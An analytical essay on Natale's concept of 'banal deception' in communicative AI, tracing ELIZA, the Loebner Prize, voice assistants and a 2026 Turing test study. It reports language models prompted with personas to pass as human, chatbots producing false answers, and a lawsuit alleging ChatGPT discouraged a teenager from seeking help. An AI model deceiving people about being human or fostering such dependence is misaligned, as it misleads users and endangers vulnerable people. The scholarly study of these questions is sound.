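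A narrower rule would count a feature as deceptive only if it exists because of a false impression it gives. ChatGPT's "I" might well qualify, but the missing frequencies would not. Natale would probably find this rule too strict. It would make deception a common feature of communicative AI that designers could remove, rather than part of the technology's essence.

A second objection is that deceiving someone requires an intention to mislead them. This doesn't affect Natale's account of the imitation game, because anyone who programs a machine to play it intends to fool the interrogator. The objection is stronger against banal deception, since the designer of a voice assistant may just want people to find it easy to use. Natale seemed to concede part of the point in 2021, when he preferred the word "deception" to "illusion" because deception "implies some form of agency", and so directs attention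 to the developers who work towards an effect.

In the 2024 article, Natale argues that we shouldn't limit deception to cases with an identifiable deceiver. His reasons are that outsiders can rarely trace a feature to a particular choice by a designer, and that much of what happens on a digital platform depends on algorithms, which don't obviously have intentions.

The difficulty of tracing an intention is a weak reason to define deception without it, because an intention that nobody can prove may still have existed. The point about algorithms is much stronger. If a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings and users prefer warm replies, the chatbot will become warmer, and people may come to feel that it cares about them, although nobody at the company planned this. Biologists similarly call a hoverfly's stripes deceptive because birds mistake the fly for a wasp, without assuming that the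 fly intends to deceive them.

Natale's two positions are compatible, at least for features that somebody chose. A designer can try to make a voice assistant feel familiar without intending to mislead anyone. The designer still exercises agency, which is enough to make them responsible for false impressions that were easy to foresee. When a feature emerged from training, there is less agency, though the company did choose the training method. "Illusion" might be the better word for those features.

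### False answers and willing users

Other researchers have applied the term "banal deception" to subjects further from the Turing test, and Natale has encouraged this. In the 2024 article he applies it to chatbots' false statements. He cites Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who argue that ChatGPT is a "bullshit machine" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk that is indifferent to truth. They distinguish this from lying because the model has no intention to deceive. Natale thinks their description fits banal deception perfectly, since ChatGPT produces falsehoods in its normal operation.

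Zhan, Xu and colleagues use the term this way in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025). They surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States and interviewed 12 of them in early 2024. Of the 220, about 54% reported oversimplified answers, 47% outdated information and 16% fabricated stories. After such experiences, 54% kept using ChatGPT, 39% cut down and 7% stopped. Half held its designers responsible, while 21% blamed ChatGPT itself, the kind of attribution that interests Natale.

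These figures don't measure how often chatbots mislead people, because Zhan and colleagues admitted only participants who had already come across deceptive answers, and supplied the main categories themselves. The chatbots were also much weaker than today's. The larger problem is how broadly the word "deception" is used. An oversimplified answer may be a bad one, but if it counts as deception, so do most school textbooks. In 2021 Natale wrote that banal deception "always has some potential value to the user", which is hard to say of a fabricated story. By 2024 he said only that it can have such value.

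Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, are more interested in Natale's idea that users actively exploit their own capacity to fall into deception. Their position paper reports no new data and describes deception as "co-produced" by a model's training and the user's own projection. They reason that if users contribute to the deception, they can also withdraw from it. They suggest adding friction to conversations, giving people tools to intervene, and auditing long interactions instead of static screenshots.

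Narwane and colleagues cite the survey as finding that language models exploit people's tendency to believe what they are told. The survey can't support this claim, because it asked people about their experiences and opinions and didn't measure that tendency.

Their main example is *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide. The parents allege that ChatGPT became his main source of companionship and discouraged him from seeking help elsewhere. Narwane and colleagues admit that calling users complicit may seem harsh, and they note that children are less able to resist. An adult who enjoys pretending that a chatbot is a friend is exploiting their own capacity to fall into deception, but it would be very strange to say this of a distressed teenager who has come to depend on one.

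## How far the idea shaped the history of AI

Natale argues that today's chatbots and voice assistants come out of a long effort by AI researchers to learn how people react to machines and to build that knowledge into their software. He traces this effort to Turing's intuition that users' behaviour matters as much as the machine's, though he grants that tricking humans "was never the main objective of AI".

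Even if researchers designed for users' perceptions, they may not have got the idea from Turing. A similar technique isn't enough to show influence. In his wider history, Natale describes how film and recorded sound exploit the limits of our senses, and he calls the rise of physiology, psychology and the social sciences the key event in media history since the nineteenth century. Programmers, like film-makers, could have learned about their audiences without Turing. Better evidence would be a designer who cites the test, or a project that copies its rules.

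The test may also have influenced people without passing on this intuition. In an article on ELIZA, *If software is narrative* (2018), Natale calls it "beyond doubt" that the test helped to set practical goals for AI researchers. He points to Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, which credits the test with a key role in the approach of building computers that act like humans. But a researcher can try to make a machine act like a human without taking an interest in its users. Gonçalves writes that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, took Turing's proposal as a definition of the problem, which was to get machines to do what we would call intelligent in a human, and that they never thought of running the test.

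### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966. The program looks for keywords in what the user types and applies a rule attached to the highest-ranked one. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, gives the example "It seems that you hate me". The program recognises only "you" and "me", and splits the sentence into four parts around them. It drops the first part, swaps the pronouns and adds a stock phrase, which produces "What makes you think I hate you". It would do the same with any other words in place of "hate". When it finds no keyword, it prints a remark such as "Please go on" or returns to something the user typed earlier.

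Weizenbaum made these very thin replies credible by giving the program the role of a psychotherapist. Suppose you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride, and he answers, "Tell me about boats." You would assume he had some purpose in asking, not that he had never heard of boats. Weizenbaum points out that the speaker makes this assumption, true or not, and that it preserves the speaker's sense of being heard. He chose the psychiatric interview because it is one of the few kinds of conversation in which one side can pretend to know almost nothing about the world.

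ELIZA is therefore an excellent example of a program with a researcher's knowledge of users built into it. The evidence that Weizenbaum got the idea from Turing is fairly good but incomplete. In his earlier article on making a computer appear intelligent, he proposed measuring a programmer's success by the percentage of observers fooled, multiplied by the time they took to catch on. This is quite close to Turing's forecast, which also combined a percentage with a length of time. In the 1966 paper, he reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human, and, as Gonçalves notes, he called this a "striking form of Turing's test". He then asked how to design a more rigorous experiment.

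So Weizenbaum had the test in mind by the time he published, but that doesn't show that he built ELIZA to pass it. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he meant it as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, and its reputation as the first chatbot is due in large part to accidents of timing and to copies spreading without his involvement.

Gonçalves thinks Weizenbaum took over the test and changed it, because Turing would have barred a machine engineered specifically to pass. He cites a 1951 lecture in which Turing discusses speeding up a machine's education and warns that arranging its experiences so that it automatically grew into an intended form would be "a gross form of cheating". The lecture is good evidence that Turing cared about learning. But Gonçalves goes too far when he concludes that Turing ruled out trickery, since the deliberately wrong sums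 in the 1950 article are a trick.

Weizenbaum expected ELIZA's appeal to end once he had explained it. He opened the 1966 paper by saying that when someone explains a program plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks, "I could have written that". Turing had predicted much the same in 1948 about anyone who works out a machine's rules. But IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts that people still felt close to ELIZA after Weizenbaum told them it understood nothing. His secretary, who had watched him build it over many months, insisted that he leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

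The famous story about the secretary is only one anecdote. Natale observes that people have retold it countless times, and that it turned ELIZA's history into a simple tale about deception. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with computers, suggests that the secretary may have wanted to keep up the illusion. The secretary may also just have been thinking aloud. People want privacy when they write in a diary, even though they don't believe the diary understands them.

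Weizenbaum didn't like what he saw, and in 1967 he redesigned ELIZA to reveal its misunderstandings. He was appalled when Kenneth Colby, a psychologist at Stanford, hoped that a similar program could treat several hundred patients an hour. According to IEEE Spectrum, the experience also made him question Turing's idea that a convincing conversation is a sign of intelligence. Turing may therefore have influenced Weizenbaum partly by giving him an idea to argue against.

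### The Loebner Prize

The Loebner Prize is the clearest case of direct influence, because its organisers took the format from Turing's game. The entrepreneur Hugh Loebner established the contest, which first ran in 1991 and continued into the 2010s. The early entrants learned at least as much from ELIZA as from Turing. Gonçalves reports that the first three prizes went to Joseph Weintraub, a programmer with a psychology degree, for his program PC Therapist.

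Some of the tricks had nothing to do with conversation. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford describe a winning program that sometimes "mistyped" a word, then backspaced and corrected it at the speed of a human typist. They also report that some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-composed paragraphs full of information. Judges identified several programs at the first hint of resemblance to ELIZA, whose style some people had found quite human in the 1960s, so expectations of how machines sound had evidently changed.

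This fits well with Natale's argument in the book that the contest was poor at measuring progress in AI but good at revealing which circumstances lead people to attribute intelligence to a machine. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber was more critical of the first contest. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1993), he argues that it had no clear purpose, that its design prevented any useful outcome, and that it was inappropriate for the technology of the time.

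The contest is weaker evidence about AI research as a whole, because some of the field's leading figures rejected it. In 1995 Minsky urged Loebner to revoke his "stupid prize" and end the "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign". Minsky had called Turing's article "brilliant" in 1967, and he apparently saw no contradiction between admiring it and despising a contest based on its game. This supports Gonçalves's account of what the founders took from Turing.

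### Researchers who rejected the goal

Hayes and Ford went further than Minsky and attacked the test itself. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, a 1995 paper for a major AI conference, they argue that passing it is not a sensible goal for the field. One of their complaints is about experimental design. The game tests for the absence of a difference between two players, so a success may mean only that the judge asked the wrong questions, and a failure doesn't show the programmer how much progress the program has made.

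Hayes and Ford also object that, to pass the test, a machine would have to think constantly about the impression it was making and hide any talent that humans lack. They say its builders would be making "an artificial con artist". They compare this with the early history of flight, when inventors copied birds and one patented a flying suit covered in feathers. Progress came when people stopped imitating birds. Hayes and Ford think the most useful programs are often valuable because they aren't like us, and they mention the AI techniques already used in cameras, photocopiers and cars.

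The paper offers evidence both for and against the idea's influence. Hayes and Ford wanted the test gone, so they had no reason to exaggerate its importance, yet they write that it "has always partly defined the field". They quote a 1993 textbook by Matthew Ginsberg that defines AI as building a system that can reliably pass the test. They also complain that engineers avoided calling their successes AI because those successes didn't resemble a person. But all of this concerns the test as a standard of human likeness. A programmer who accepted Ginsberg's definition could spend a career on grammar and logic without wondering how users perceive machines. The work on cameras and photocopiers also went ahead without the test.

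The *spheres* reviewer makes a related criticism, that Natale's book follows approaches in which machines imitate humans. The reviewer says it could have included research concerned less with whether machines are, or seem, as intelligent as people, and more with finding new ways to understand intelligence. Natale's focus on communicative AI explains the omission, but it also limits what his history can prove, because anyone who studies only programs designed to talk with users will naturally find that their designers thought about users.

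### Siri, Alexa and Duplex

In a passage that the *spheres* review quotes, Natale writes that Siri and Alexa have adopted some of the Loebner contestants' strategies. The contestants wanted judges to believe that a program was human, whereas the assistants' designers want users to keep feeling that they are in a social exchange, because that makes the products easier to use. This is another case of banal deception. Natale notes that people wish their assistants goodnight while knowing that the assistants won't sleep. He also cites interviews by the communication researcher Andrea Guzman, in which Siri's users wondered whether it made them lazy or whether it was rude to talk to a phone in company, but not whether Siri was a person.

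ELIZA's influence on the designers is easier to document than any influence from Turing or the Loebner Prize. *Reading ELIZA* credits it with "some inspiration" for Siri, Alexa and ChatGPT. For *The Programming Era* (2023), a historian of the arts interviewed dozens of conversation designers between 2018 and 2022, concentrating on people who had left full-time careers in the arts, and traced a genealogy of their work that centres on ELIZA. But these designers' backgrounds suggest that their skills also came from the arts, since a novelist or an actor already knows how to make a voice sound like a character.

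The pauses and hesitations of Google Duplex may recall Turing's hidden player, but the design alone doesn't show that Turing influenced it. A company that wants a hair salon to stay on the line and take a booking would have an obvious reason to make the caller sound natural even if Turing had never proposed his test.

### Language models in the three-player game

Natale was right when he wrote in 2021 that no program could yet pass the test, but that has since changed. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 students from the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, an online recruitment service. Each participant played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a human and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which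 was the human. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games.

The machines included OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and a version of ELIZA, used to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. In some games, a "persona" prompt told the model to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without the persona, the prompt still told the model it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator it was human.

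| Machine | Win rate overall | Students who identified it correctly | Online participants who identified it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 31% | 24% |
| LLaMa with persona | 56% | 55% | 35% |
| LLaMa without persona | 38% | 74% | 53% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 72% | 58% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 82% | 73% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 83% | 75% |

Turing forecast that interrogators would be right at most 70% of the time. GPT-4.5 without a persona meets that forecast overall, since interrogators correctly identified it 64% of the time. It narrowly misses among students alone, who were right in 72% of games (47 of 65), though a two-point gap means very little in so small a sample. Among the online participants, ELIZA comes within three points of the forecast. A program from 1966 shouldn't get that close to any serious standard of intelligence, which is another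 reason not to treat Turing's forecast as a pass mark.

Jones and Bergen use a stricter rule, under which a machine passes if interrogators do no better than guessing. Both models pass with the persona, but not reliably without it. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over a real person nearly three times in four, far more often than the rule requires. These results can't be compared with Turing's own benchmark, the score in the man-and-woman game, because Jones and Bergen didn't run that game.

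Five minutes is short, so they repeated the experiment with 205 online participants and fifteen-minute conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa won 56%. ELIZA won 17%, down from 27% among the online participants in the shorter games. The extra time seems to have hurt ELIZA, but both language models still passed.

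The interrogators mostly didn't ask the sort of questions Turing imagined. In the five-minute games, 61% of conversations included small talk and half included questions about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. Only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%), and some said they could "just tell". Verdicts that a witness was human because they didn't know something were among the most accurate. A few interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

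Much of this evidence supports Natale's reading. Instructions to be shy and use slang turned GPT-4.5 from a player that usually lost into one that usually beat real humans, though nobody would say that the instructions made it more intelligent. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a far less capable program. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game compares a player's behaviour with the interrogator's idea of how humans and machines behave. This explains how a machine can win more often than a person, which would be strange if the game measured humanity directly.

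But the machine's abilities matter too. ELIZA is nearly all persona, and interrogators reliably rejected it. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa received the same persona, yet GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games and LLaMa 56%, a difference that must come largely from the models. A good persona can't make up for a program's inability to hold a conversation, though the wrong one can make a capable model lose. These results fit the modest version of the perception reading if the word "only" is removed from it. They count against the strong version, which implies that a change of slang could change how intelligent a machine is.

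Jones and Bergen's persona prompts also bear on whether the Turing test shaped language models. A persona prompt works somewhat like ELIZA's script, which Weizenbaum also kept separate from the program, but this is only a resemblance. Jones and Bergen note that a model with no prompt would fail trivially, for instance by admitting that it is an AI. A company building a model for Turing's game would be unlikely to leave that behaviour in. The models can play the game when asked, though. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, adding that they seem to be really good at it.

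### The interrogator's position

Samuel Collins, an anthropologist at Towson University, thinks the test now reveals more about people than about computers. In *Stuck in the Turing Matrix*, Collins (2026) argues that it "describes the positions we humans occupy". A professor who suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay is in the interrogator's position. Someone who sends AI-written messages to a date is in the machine's position, and a programmer whose boss compares their code with a chatbot's is in the position of the other human player.

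Collins collected posts and comments about AI from three Reddit forums: 8,263 from one critical of work, 4,426 from one for professors and 2,716 from one about dating. He used software to group them by the pairs of words that occurred together most often, then placed the main groups on a grid according to how deceptive and how authentic the behaviour seemed. He relied on his own judgement for the placements, which he admits are debatable. Some groups barely concern AI, including one about the deaths of whistleblowers at Boeing. The posts are therefore more useful as illustrations than as a measure of how often people find themselves in these positions.

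Collins cites Natale approvingly, but Collins's examples provide little evidence about Turing's influence on designers. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay is trying to get a grade, and the technology makes this resemble the imitation game by accident. The comparison is still good, partly because it shows how people can change the rules. Collins notes that we usually have to judge from the text alone, as Turing's interrogator does, instead of watching someone write. Some professors, though, were discussing a return to oral exams.
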